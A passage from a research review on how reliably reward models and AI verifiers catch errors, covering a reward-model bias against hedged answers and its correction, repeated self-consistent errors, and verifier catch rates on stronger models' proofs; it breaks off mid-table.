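| DeBERTa | 32.0% → 50.8% | 46.0% → 50.5% | 40.1% → 46.1% | 42.3% → 48.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% → 58.6% | 30.9% → 78.2% | 24.4% → 46.8% | 31.7% → 54.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% → 78.1% | 55.6% → 79.9% | 62.8% → 73.5% | 46.7% → 65.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% → 68.2% | 56.8% → 81.3% | 77.7% → 80.9% | 38.6% → 67.7% |
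| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% → 68.1% | 46.3% → 73.0% | 66.8% → 81.1% | 43.0% → 66.5% |

On GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of the grade-school math problems, the uncorrected Skywork-Llama-8B chose the plain wrong answer nearly three times out of four. It did much better on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions. Across the four datasets, hedging the right answer lowered this model's accuracy by 27.1 points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 9.4 points, the smallest drop of the five models, despite its extreme scores for sentence openings. This may be because its accuracy was already low.

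When both answers were wrong, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged version in only 0.7% of GSM8K-MC pairs. But on PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the hedged wrong answer over the plain one 62.6% of the time.

The correction needs no retraining. Fein and colleagues recorded the reward model's final-layer values at the last token of hedged and plain versions of the same answers, using about 500 questions from most datasets. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, along which hedged and plain texts differ. For each new text with internal values h, they compute

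h′ = h − α(p · h)p

and let the output layer score h′ instead of h. With α = 1, this removes everything that lies along p. After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged right answer over the plain wrong one in 68.1% of GSM8K-MC pairs, and the hedged wrong answer over the plain wrong one in 60.2%.

### What the correction costs

The correction hardly reduced overall ranking accuracy. The five models averaged 70.1% on RewardBench 2 both before and after it, although DeBERTa fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. The correction more clearly disrupted the ideal order. On GSM8K-MC questions where Skywork-Llama-8B ranked the plain right answer above the plain wrong one, it had always preferred the plain right answer to the hedged right answer. After the correction it did so only 59.9% of the time, so on about two in five of these questions a policy would get a higher reward by hedging the right answer.

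Removing a direction can also discard useful information. In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached the labels "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers, and checked whether a reward model favoured higher labels on the questions it ranked correctly. Fully removing the directions for these labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. Removing them at half strength made none of the three worse. Developers would therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model.

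The hedging correction also shrank the average reward gap between preferred and rejected responses on RewardBench 2, from 20.2 points to 5.2 in one Skywork model. This needn't affect best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores. It can matter in reinforcement learning, which usually includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant is equivalent to dividing the strength of that penalty by the same constant. Cutting the gaps to about a quarter would therefore make the penalty weigh roughly four times as much, unless developers rescale the rewards.

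Correcting one bias can also push a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted a penalty for long answers from the reward. The answers became shorter, but the policy became overconfident in its wording and less accurate on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. In the control run, without the length penalty, the policy's expressed confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels over the 600 training steps. The reward model scores hedged answers much lower, yet training on its scores did not make the policy sound more certain, so a bias in the scores may not carry over to the policy. Lamparth and colleagues did not train a policy with a hedging correction, so its side effects are unknown.

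### Do these results apply to real errors?

A reward model can penalise hedges and still detect errors. Suppose it gives a plain right answer 5 points and a plain wrong answer 3, and deducts 3 points for a hedge. A hedged right answer then scores 2, below the plain wrong one. The model still scores the right answer above the wrong one when both are hedged or both are plain, so it does detect the error, but it deducts more for hedging than for being wrong.

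The corrected scores provide some evidence that this happens. If a reward model had no information about correctness, removing its reaction to hedges should leave it choosing a hedged right answer over a plain wrong one about 50% of the time. DeBERTa ended up close to that on all four datasets. Skywork-Llama-8B chose the right answer 73.0% of the time on MMLU, a test of academic subjects. A new preference for hedges can't explain this, because the model chose the hedged version of a wrong answer over the plain version only 47.1% of the time. Its internal values must already have contained information about which answer was right. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's 78.2% on the same test is much weaker evidence, because after the correction it chose the hedged version of a wrong answer 82.9% of the time. Its result may therefore reflect only a preference for hedges.

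The test answers are also artificial. Each is a short answer with no working and one fixed phrase added, whereas a policy's own hedges vary and may reflect real doubt. The correction does seem to extend beyond the fixed phrase. On RewardBench 2, it changed which response a reward model favoured in 257 cases, and a language-model judge rated the newly favoured responses as expressing more uncertainty (3.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40). But that rating doesn't show whether they were more often correct.

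Many real candidate sets may contain few hedges to penalise. When models weren't prompted to express confidence, only 5% of the answers that Zhou and colleagues collected contained any marker of certainty or doubt. If a policy writes ten answers without such markers, a hedging penalty can't change their order, and which one ranks first depends on how well the reward model judges their content. The penalty matters when some candidates hedge and others don't, or when training discourages hedging. Training can also make wrong answers more persuasive in ways that don't involve hedging.

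None of these experiments measured how often reward models catch errors that a policy worded confidently without intervention by the experimenters. They also varied only expressed confidence, so they don't show how reward models handle errors in which the policy's internal confidence is high. Removing a reward model's bias against hedges also doesn't give it factual knowledge it lacks.

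## Can a reward model catch an error the policy makes every time?

If a policy answers the same question repeatedly, some of its errors will change and others will appear every time. When answers conflict, a checker can tell that some are wrong, because at most one can be right. When the same error appears every time, comparing the policy's answers won't reveal it. A reward model might still catch the error, because it scores each answer without seeing the others. But the reward model also starts as a pretrained language model, so it may have learned the same mistake.

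### How common repeated errors are

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) define such errors precisely in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They generate the policy's main answer by choosing the most probable token at each step, then draw 15 more answers with some randomness (a temperature of 0.5). Two answers are equivalent if a language-inference model classifies each as implying the other. A wrong main answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples are equivalent to it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

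In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science questions (SciQ) and trivia (TriviaQA), inconsistent errors fell markedly as models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Suppose a small model makes 100 self-consistent errors and 300 inconsistent ones, and a large model makes 100 and 60. The large model is wrong much less often, but 62.5% of its errors are ones it always repeats, compared with 25% for the small model.

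Those models date from 2024, but later studies also found many errors among repeated answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, at least 80% of the samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

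Some of this consistency comes from the multiple-choice format. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1's majority answer stayed the same in content on only 56% of the questions tested, so the model was partly choosing by position. But reordering the options does not remove the problem. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that twelve models, tested on the same questions in several presentations, gave the same wrong answer every time on 12.1% to 27.0% of questions.

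### Why resampling misses them

Semantic entropy is a widely used detector that samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how spread out the groups are:

entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. Ten answers split evenly between two meanings have an entropy of 0.69, and ten answers with one meaning have an entropy of 0. A self-consistent error therefore has the lowest possible entropy and looks as trustworthy as a consistently correct answer.

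An error the policy makes every time has zero entropy, so it can even look more trustworthy than the average right answer. Suppose 92% of right answers also have zero entropy and the other 8% vary a little. The errors then tie with the 92% and look less suspect than the 8%. Since a tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.92 × 0.5 = 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The 92% is only an illustration, but Tan and colleagues did measure an AUROC of 0.46 for Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ. The table gives the AUROC of their detectors in that setting.

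| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Policy's own true/false judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Semantic entropy fails partly because self-consistent errors are defined as errors that do not vary. Token probabilities also depend closely on how often an answer recurs. The drop in the probes' performance is more informative. The probes are small neural networks that predict from the policy's internal values whether its answer is wrong, so they could in principle detect any internal trace of an error. They still do much better than guessing, but self-consistent errors evidently leave a weaker trace.

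*When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) works out when agreement can be trusted. If P is the probability of the right answer and β that of the most common wrong one, the spread of the wrong answers is

L = (1 − P) / β

Since 1 − P is at most 1, β can't exceed 1/L. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over three alternatives, any answer with a probability above one third must be right. If there is only one wrong answer, L is 1 and no level of agreement rules out an error. On questions where a model's most common answer was wrong, the median L was only 1.33 to 1.50, depending on the model. At those medians, agreement must exceed roughly 67% to 75% to rule out an error, and the half of those questions with an L below their model's median needed even more. Calculating L for a new question requires knowing the right answer.

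Some systems save money by calling a verifier only when the policy's samples disagree, so errors that the policy repeats in every sample never reach the verifier. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports results for one such rule. On JEEBench, a set of difficult exam problems, only 10.1% of questions skipped the verifier, but 46.2% of the answers to those questions were wrong.

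### Errors despite knowledge, and errors from wrong knowledge

A policy can repeatedly get a question wrong under one prompt even though it answers correctly under another. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, selected questions that a policy reliably answered correctly, then asked them again inside a longer prompt. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In another, a student is taking a test he only needs to pass. These settings made the policies get some questions wrong.

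Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways, including the probability of the answer's first token and semantic entropy. For each measure, they found the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors still counted as certain by that threshold. About 20% of the errors from Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version tuned to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of at least 0.9, so that policy's certainty was an even poorer guide to whether its answers were right.

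The confident errors recurred on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Of the TriviaQA questions on which Mistral made a confident error in at least one of the two settings, 28% had one in both, compared with 5% for random sets of errors of the same size. Rephrasing the question could expose such errors when resampling does not. Simhi and colleagues deliberately excluded the harder case of a policy that has learned a wrong fact.

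In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) use rephrasing to tell the two cases apart. They put each question to a policy in 30 paraphrases, with several instructions and sampling settings. If the policy answers any version correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If it answers none correctly and never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. The policy may give different wrong answers to different paraphrases, so a confabulation need not be a self-consistent error. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods, corrections worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. For confabulations, the policy's internal values were more informative than anything in its output.

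*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses extra questions and repeated sampling to sort errors by apparent cause. In a wrong-knowledge error, the policy settles firmly on a false fact or a faulty calculation. In an unstable-inference error, its answer changes between runs. On TriviaQA, 47.6% of errors came from wrong knowledge and 2.4% from unstable inference, while on grade-school mathematics the shares were 7.2% and 20.0%. Most of the remaining errors came from missing knowledge or from distracting words in the question. The sorting rules differed between benchmarks, so the shares are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that resampling helps much less on trivia than on grade-school mathematics.

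Tong and colleagues argue that comparing answers with outside evidence is the most direct way to detect wrong knowledge. On questions about scientists, a checker that could read the scientists' full profiles reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.528 for semantic entropy. But wrong knowledge caused only 5.4% of the errors in that test, so the result shows that evidence helps detect factual errors in general. A reward model that reads only the question and the answer has no such evidence, so it must either have learned the right fact or notice something wrong in the text.

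### Signals inside the policy

A policy's internal values can contain information about an error that is missing from its output. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested this on FinQA, a set of questions that require calculations from company filings. An answer counted as confident if eight resampled answers all matched it. Three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters were wrong on 15% to 23% of their confident answers.

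Linear probes detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77. Single signals from the output, such as a token probability or the policy's own true/false judgement, reached 0.55 to 0.62 at best. Part of the probes' lead over guessing does not come from what the policy had learned, since a probe on an untrained network with random parameters reached 0.63 in a pilot covering all answers, presumably by using surface features of the text.

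Wang also trained probes on the policy's internal values from before it started answering. These reached an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.73, so much of the signal must reflect whether the policy tends to get that sort of question wrong. This is useful for deciding which answers a person should check. Reviewing the 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers that the full probe ranked as most suspect caught 40% of its confident errors, compared with 23% when ranking by the policy's own judgement. But a signal that exists before the answer can't help choose between several answers to one question, because it is the same for all of them. The probes' AUROC also fell by 0.07 to 0.16 when Wang moved them between FinQA and another financial dataset.

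Asking a policy to check its own answers reveals less. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, its own answers to trivia questions. It rejected 32% of the wrong answers and 2% of the right ones. The 32% covers all its errors, and the rate for self-consistent errors alone may be lower.

The same model was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers that it had not written. It may favour its own text, but its own errors also come only from questions it failed, while wrong answers from elsewhere can concern questions it would get right. *Verification Mirage* (2026) separates some of these influences for questions about medical images. Even after the analysis adjusted for how lenient each verifier was and how easily each model's errors passed in general, every verifier was more likely to accept an error it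 had made itself.

### What a second model adds

A second model can catch an error that the policy always repeats if it has not learned the same mistake. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. They therefore gave the policy's answers to a second language model, trained another probe on that model's internal values, and combined the two scores:

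combined score = (1 − λ) × policy probe + λ × second-model probe

They chose λ on validation data. With Llama-3.1-8B as the policy and Qwen2.5-14B as the second model, the AUROC for self-consistent errors on SciQ rose from 0.73 to 0.83 when the training data came from TriviaQA, and from 0.79 to 0.87 when it came from SciQ.

The second model's size mattered more than its family, though a weaker model from a different family still helped. For answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the policy probe alone scored 0.83. Adding a probe on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised this to 0.85, although the Llama probe was slightly worse on its own. A probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.87 alone and 0.88 combined with the policy probe.

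Other studies suggest that models are less independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while random choices would match 33% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

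Newer models show the same pattern. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with each of three Anthropic models on questions that both models in the pair got wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option as GPT-4.1 on 10 of 15 such questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of 14, about twice the rate expected by chance. Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 6 of 12, which could be a coincidence. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), pairs of models answering questions about images chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of their shared errors, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key instead. On 8.9% of the questions, all the readable answers agreed with each other but not with the key, which is close to the rate at which other researchers have found mistakes in it.

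The correlation figures are consistent with the 9.6% because they exclude questions that the second model answers correctly. Suppose a policy makes self-consistent errors on 100 questions, and a second model gets 80 of those right and repeats the policy's error on 10 of the other 20. The overlap is 10%, but the two models agree on half of their shared failures. The second model is a useful judge on the 80 questions it gets right but a poor one on the other 20. Multiple-choice tests also raise agreement by limiting the number of possible wrong answers.

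In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) measured how further checks affect a wrong majority answer. Three open reasoning models answered 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times each. They then collected eight more attempts from various sources and recorded whether at least five agreed. The table covers only questions on which the original majority answer was wrong.

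| Source of the eight attempts | Agreed on the same wrong answer | Agreed on a different answer | No sufficient agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | 30.8% | 4.5% | 64.7% |
| Programs written by the same model | 10.6% | 19.9% | 69.5% |
| Less accurate model | 21.7% | 13.7% | 64.6% |
| More accurate model | 16.5% | 41.1% | 42.4% |

Even a more accurate model confirmed the wrong answer about one time in six. Running a program helped even with the same model, perhaps because it avoids slips in long calculations. The rows for other models cover different sets of original errors, so small differences between them mean little. Combining two models showed no clear advantage over using the better one alone, which suggests the second model helped mainly by being more accurate.

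Ma and Zhang's second models solved the problems again, whereas a reward model only judges a finished text. Evidence on judges is also mixed. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), six set-ups with a different model as reviewer caught 35% to 58% of factual errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. A judge of a different design may therefore make the same errors. Conversely, *VeriHarness* (2026) argues that a verifier with the same parameters as the policy can still find errors if it looks up a source for a specific claim or repeats a specific calculation.

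### The nearest tests of reward models

A search of research preprints found no direct test of reward models on self-consistent errors. The studies by Wang and by Tan and colleagues tested probes and uncertainty measures, but no separately trained model that scores the text. A reward model resembles the second model in a cross-model probe, since both read an answer that another model wrote. But Tan and colleagues trained their probes specifically to recognise wrong answers, with self-consistent errors among the examples, whereas most reward models learn from general comparisons.

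The closest evidence comes from *Fixing the Broken Compass*, in which Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested an outcome reward model and a process reward model on competition mathematics. For each question, they took the highest-scoring wrong solution and counted how many of all the samples had the same final answer. Usually fewer than five did, and frequent wrong answers seldom scored highest. They conclude that reward models struggle most with rare errors, which are less like the models' training data.

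The count is weak evidence that reward models handle repeated errors well. On a question that the policy nearly always gets right, every wrong answer is rare, so even random scores would produce part of the pattern. The count also compares wrong solutions only with each other, so a frequent wrong answer could score below a rare one and still score above the right answer.

Li and colleagues' results on difficult questions are more encouraging. Where the policy was right at most once in ten attempts, choosing the solution with the highest reward was more accurate than taking a majority vote. The reward models must have scored some uncommon right answers above more common wrong ones. But this requires a right answer among the samples, and there is none when the error is self-consistent. In Ma and Zhang's experiment, when the majority answer was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 samples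 only 43% of the time.

Li and colleagues propose a remedy that could make frequent errors harder to reject. It adds up the normalised scores of all solutions with the same final answer, so that one unusual solution can't be selected just because the reward model overrates it. If 20 solutions with the same wrong answer score 0.4 each and 5 correct ones score 0.9 each, the method selects the wrong answer, with a total of 8 against 4.5, although the reward model ranked every correct solution higher. Overall, the method raised accuracy by up to 5 points over other ways of using the reward model, because common answers are more often right.

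Reward models may also fail to check answers against the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) tested how several changes to the input of a small process model affected its rankings of mathematical solutions. Removing the question affected the rankings least. Solutions often restate the problem, so the model may still have had much of the information it needed. But if it mainly rewards consistent reasoning, a coherent solution based on a misread question or a false fact would score well, however often the policy produced it.

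Even a reward model that recognised every self-consistent error could not correct one by ranking the samples, because they all contain it. Similarly, *TRUER* (2026) points out that GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares rewards within a group of answers, gets no signal about outcomes from a group whose rewards are all equal. Catching the error is useful only if the system can withhold the answer, look for evidence or pass the question to another model. Each of these needs a reliable cutoff score, which training on comparisons alone does not provide.

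## Are the errors of stronger models harder to catch?

A stronger policy makes fewer errors, but a verifier may miss a larger share of them. A catch rate measured on one policy would then be too high for a stronger successor. This pattern appeared in experiments with small open models and largely held in an expert-marked test of leading models from 2025. In many of these tests, weak verifiers also accepted almost everything, and researchers have proposed two explanations for this.

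### Fifteen models checking each other's answers

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 models both as policies and as generative verifiers. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024. The policies answered 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 questions on academic subjects and 901 language-reasoning questions. Each verifier saw a question and an answer, but not the correct solution.

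Strong policies mostly fail on hard problems, which could by itself make their errors look harder to catch. The researchers therefore measured catch rates only on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once, with one wrong answer per policy per problem. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Part of that gap may come from Qwen2.5-72B favouring a model from its own family, but catch rates fell as policies got stronger for nearly all verifiers and in all three areas. The trend also held for a 235-billion-parameter verifier, for two verifiers that reason at length before judging, and with two other prompts.

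Such a drop makes checking less useful. Suppose the verifier rejects 5% of right answers. If a weak policy is right half the time and the verifier catches 68% of its errors, checking cuts the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 50% to about 25%. If a strong policy is right 90% of the time and the verifier catches 17% of its errors, the share falls only from 10% to 8.8%.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that weak to medium-strength models gained the most from having their answers checked. On fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma2-27B. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points.

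### Tidy solutions built on an early mistake

One of their examples suggests why strong policies' errors go undetected. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the question asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the answer is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and gave the sum of 2 and an odd prime as odd, but then added the probabilities of all the cases and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, the verifier, detected the contradiction and calculated the correct answer, 13/18, itself. GPT-4o's solution stated early on that both numbers must be odd, which left out the case where both are 2, and reached 25/36 with no further errors. Qwen2.5-72B accepted this solution, even though it had calculated the correct answer when checking Llama-3.1-8B's.

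The proposed explanation is that weak policies tend to make surface errors, which a verifier can find without solving the problem, while strong policies more often make one wrong assumption and reason consistently from it. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search 98,782 wrong answers for three kinds of surface error: self-contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the policy, the less often its wrong answers contained such an error.

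This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because stronger policies differ in other ways too. A more direct test would compare the catch rates for a single policy's wrong answers with and without surface errors. GPT-4.1-mini may also have overlooked more surface errors in well-written answers, which would exaggerate the trend.

### Why a better verifier helps little on hard problems

Using a stronger verifier works on problems of medium difficulty, where a verifier's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability to solve the problems. On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time on average, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65%. On those with an average solve rate of 20% to 30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% of the problems and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as verifiers.

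Zhou, Xu and colleagues say the plateau occurs because even the best verifiers got many of these problems wrong. Verifiers often work out their own answer and compare it with the one they are checking, so a verifier that gets the problem wrong will reject correct answers. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms they analysed contained a mistake in the verifier's own solution.

When a question has few possible answers, this method can do worse than guessing. Suppose there are three options and the verifier always picks a wrong one. It rejects every right answer, and it accepts a wrong answer whenever the policy chose the same wrong option, which happens for half of wrong answers if the choices are independent. Its balanced accuracy is the average of 0% on right answers and 50% on wrong ones, or 25%. On hard language-reasoning questions, some verifiers did score below 50%.

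Comparing answers can't fully explain missed errors in mathematics, though. An open-ended problem has many possible wrong answers, so a verifier that solved it independently would seldom reach the policy's wrong answer by chance. A verifier that accepts the wrong answer must either share the policy's mistake or, as in the primes example, follow the policy's reasoning instead of doing its own. Being able to solve a problem is therefore not enough to verify answers to it reliably. On the easiest mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracy as verifiers differed by about 10 points.

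### Expert-marked solutions from the leading models of 2025

Solutions in those experiments were judged by their final answers, but in *Hard2Verify* (October 2025) experts marked every step. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote its 200 solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of them at Olympiad level. Fifty-two annotators spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and judged 780 of them wrong. A step that relies on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, even if its own reasoning is sound.

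The paper tested 29 verifiers. One was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a larger version of the process reward model that chose badly among reasoning models' steps in the guidance experiment described earlier. On ProcessBench, an older collection of easier problems and weaker policies, it scored 78.3 at finding the first wrong step. On the new solutions it scored 37.3. Both figures are balanced F1 scores, which combine the share of correct solutions accepted (a) and the share of wrong ones in which the verifier found the first error (b):

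balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

Balanced F1 penalises one-sided verifiers more than balanced accuracy does. If a verifier accepts 98% of correct items and catches 10% of wrong ones, its balanced accuracy is 54% but its balanced F1 is about 18%.

The best verifier, GPT-5, reached a balanced accuracy of 86.5% on individual steps and a balanced F1 of 69.7 at finding the first wrong step. The 86.5% isn't comparable with the process model's 37.3, which comes from a different task and formula. The table compares some of the verifiers on the same measures.

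| Verifier | False alarm rate, steps | Catch rate, steps | Catch rate, whole solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.6% | 78.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9% | 78.6% | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5.5% | 61.7% | 79.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.5% | 43.7% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 10.5% | 22.1% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 14.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.6% | 10.1% | 16.5% |

The weaker language models marked nearly every step correct, so their low false alarm rates are weak evidence of good judgement. The process model caught only 22.1% of wrong steps, but it flagged at least one step in 78.0% of the flawed solutions. It may often have accepted later steps that were sound in themselves but relied on an earlier mistake. It also flagged 44.4% of the fully correct solutions, so it was not lenient when judging whole solutions.

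Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three policies, made the errors that were easiest to catch, which agrees with the results from smaller models. But Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors were harder to catch than GPT-5's, even with GPT-5 as the verifier, although GPT-5 wrote more solutions that were fully correct. A policy's accuracy is therefore only a rough guide to how hard its errors are to catch.

*Hard2Verify* also had each of the three policies check its own solutions. The share of steps a policy judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. The paper suggests that verifiers may not need to be as strong as the policies they check. But the share written correctly is an easy baseline, because a verifier could match it by accepting every step.

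Longer reasoning helped more than repeated quick checks. Raising gpt-oss-120B from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting increased its balanced F1 on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. Taking a majority vote over up to 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20B made almost no difference.

### Newer models, newer tests

Developers have since replaced all of these leading models, so the 2025 scores are out of date. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini on the same 200 solutions eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it, which caught about 90% of the wrong steps. Pooling runs can only raise the catch rate and also produces more false alarms, so this figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's 78.7%.

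Their own method has a model rewrite a proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and argument, and then check each module separately. On the competition solutions, it caught about as many errors as direct checking but wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps. Research mathematics was harder, and both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors in 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error, even with eight runs. The researchers then tested the newer GPT-5.5 on 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. It found 54% of them in one direct check and 66% with modules.

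*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2026 as verifiers on 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral-exam level. Experts marked each proof as valid or invalid and located any errors. The last column of the table counts an invalid proof as caught only if the verifier's explanation also agreed with the experts.

| Model | Score for proving undergraduate problems | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Caught for the right reason |
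|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 64.5 | 21.1% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0 | 3.6% | 37.9% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0 | 21.9% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5 | 6.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 20.5 | 4.8% | 38.7% | 32.0% |

The model gpt-oss-120B appears in both tests, and its catch rate for whole solutions was 79.7% in the older one and 38.7% here, so these rates don't show that verifiers have got worse since 2025. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept plausible proofs on which an automatic verifier had given inconsistent verdicts, which made the test harder than a random sample would be. Claude Opus 4.8 was the second-best prover but had the lowest catch rate of all eleven models, slightly below that of gpt-oss-120B, which proved far fewer theorems. Claude Opus 4.8 also had the lowest false alarm rate, so leniency may explain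 its low catch rate better than a lack of mathematical ability.

Evidence from smaller models supports that reading. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi et al., 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on Olympiad-level proofs graded by people. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, but the two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. gpt-oss-120B sometimes repeated a proof's faulty argument and endorsed it, and sometimes supplied a missing argument itself and then accepted the proof as complete.

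Naik and colleagues then searched for prompts that would prevent this. One told the verifier to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. gpt-oss-120B found nearly all of 140 known errors with at least one of 12 such prompts. But some of the prompts, used alone, caused more than a third of correct proofs to be rejected. A revised set of prompts, with a proof accepted if it passed at least 8 of 12 checks, improved the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1 points.

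Verifiers often accept wrong answers, but some err more by rejecting right ones. In *VerifierBench*, 19 models wrote programs to check the work of AI agents. All of them were better at rejecting invalid results (79.2% to 96.3% rejected) than at accepting valid ones (21.1% to 70.2% accepted). GPT-6 Astra, the newest OpenAI model in the test, ranked first. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that rejected 39.2% of right answers but accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The wrong answers in that test were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a strong model's own mistakes.

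### Training data with too few wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty et al., 2026) traces the leniency of these models to their training data. In PRM800K, a widely used dataset of human-labeled solution steps, 73.1% of steps are correct, but only 14.2% of complete solutions are. This is because one mistake makes a whole solution wrong, while the correct steps before it still count as correct.

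Process models usually learn to predict each step's label separately. When such a model can't distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, it minimises its loss by predicting the overall frequency of correct steps, here about 0.73. With a cutoff of 0.5, it then accepts all of those steps. Plausible errors are the errors most likely to be accepted this way.

Their remedy, PRISM, compares steps instead. Each training example pairs a correct step with a wrong one that follows the same prefix, and the Bradley-Terry loss trains the model to score the correct one higher. The existing labels gave about 26,000 such pairs. To get more, the researchers took a later step from the same solution and treated it as a wrong continuation, because it would come too early. When solving a quadratic equation, for example, stating the root before the simplification would count as wrong. This brought the total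 to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. Training started with pairs that were easy to rank and moved to harder ones.

The researchers applied PRISM to Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and tested it on PRMBench, a collection of solutions with labelled steps.

| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
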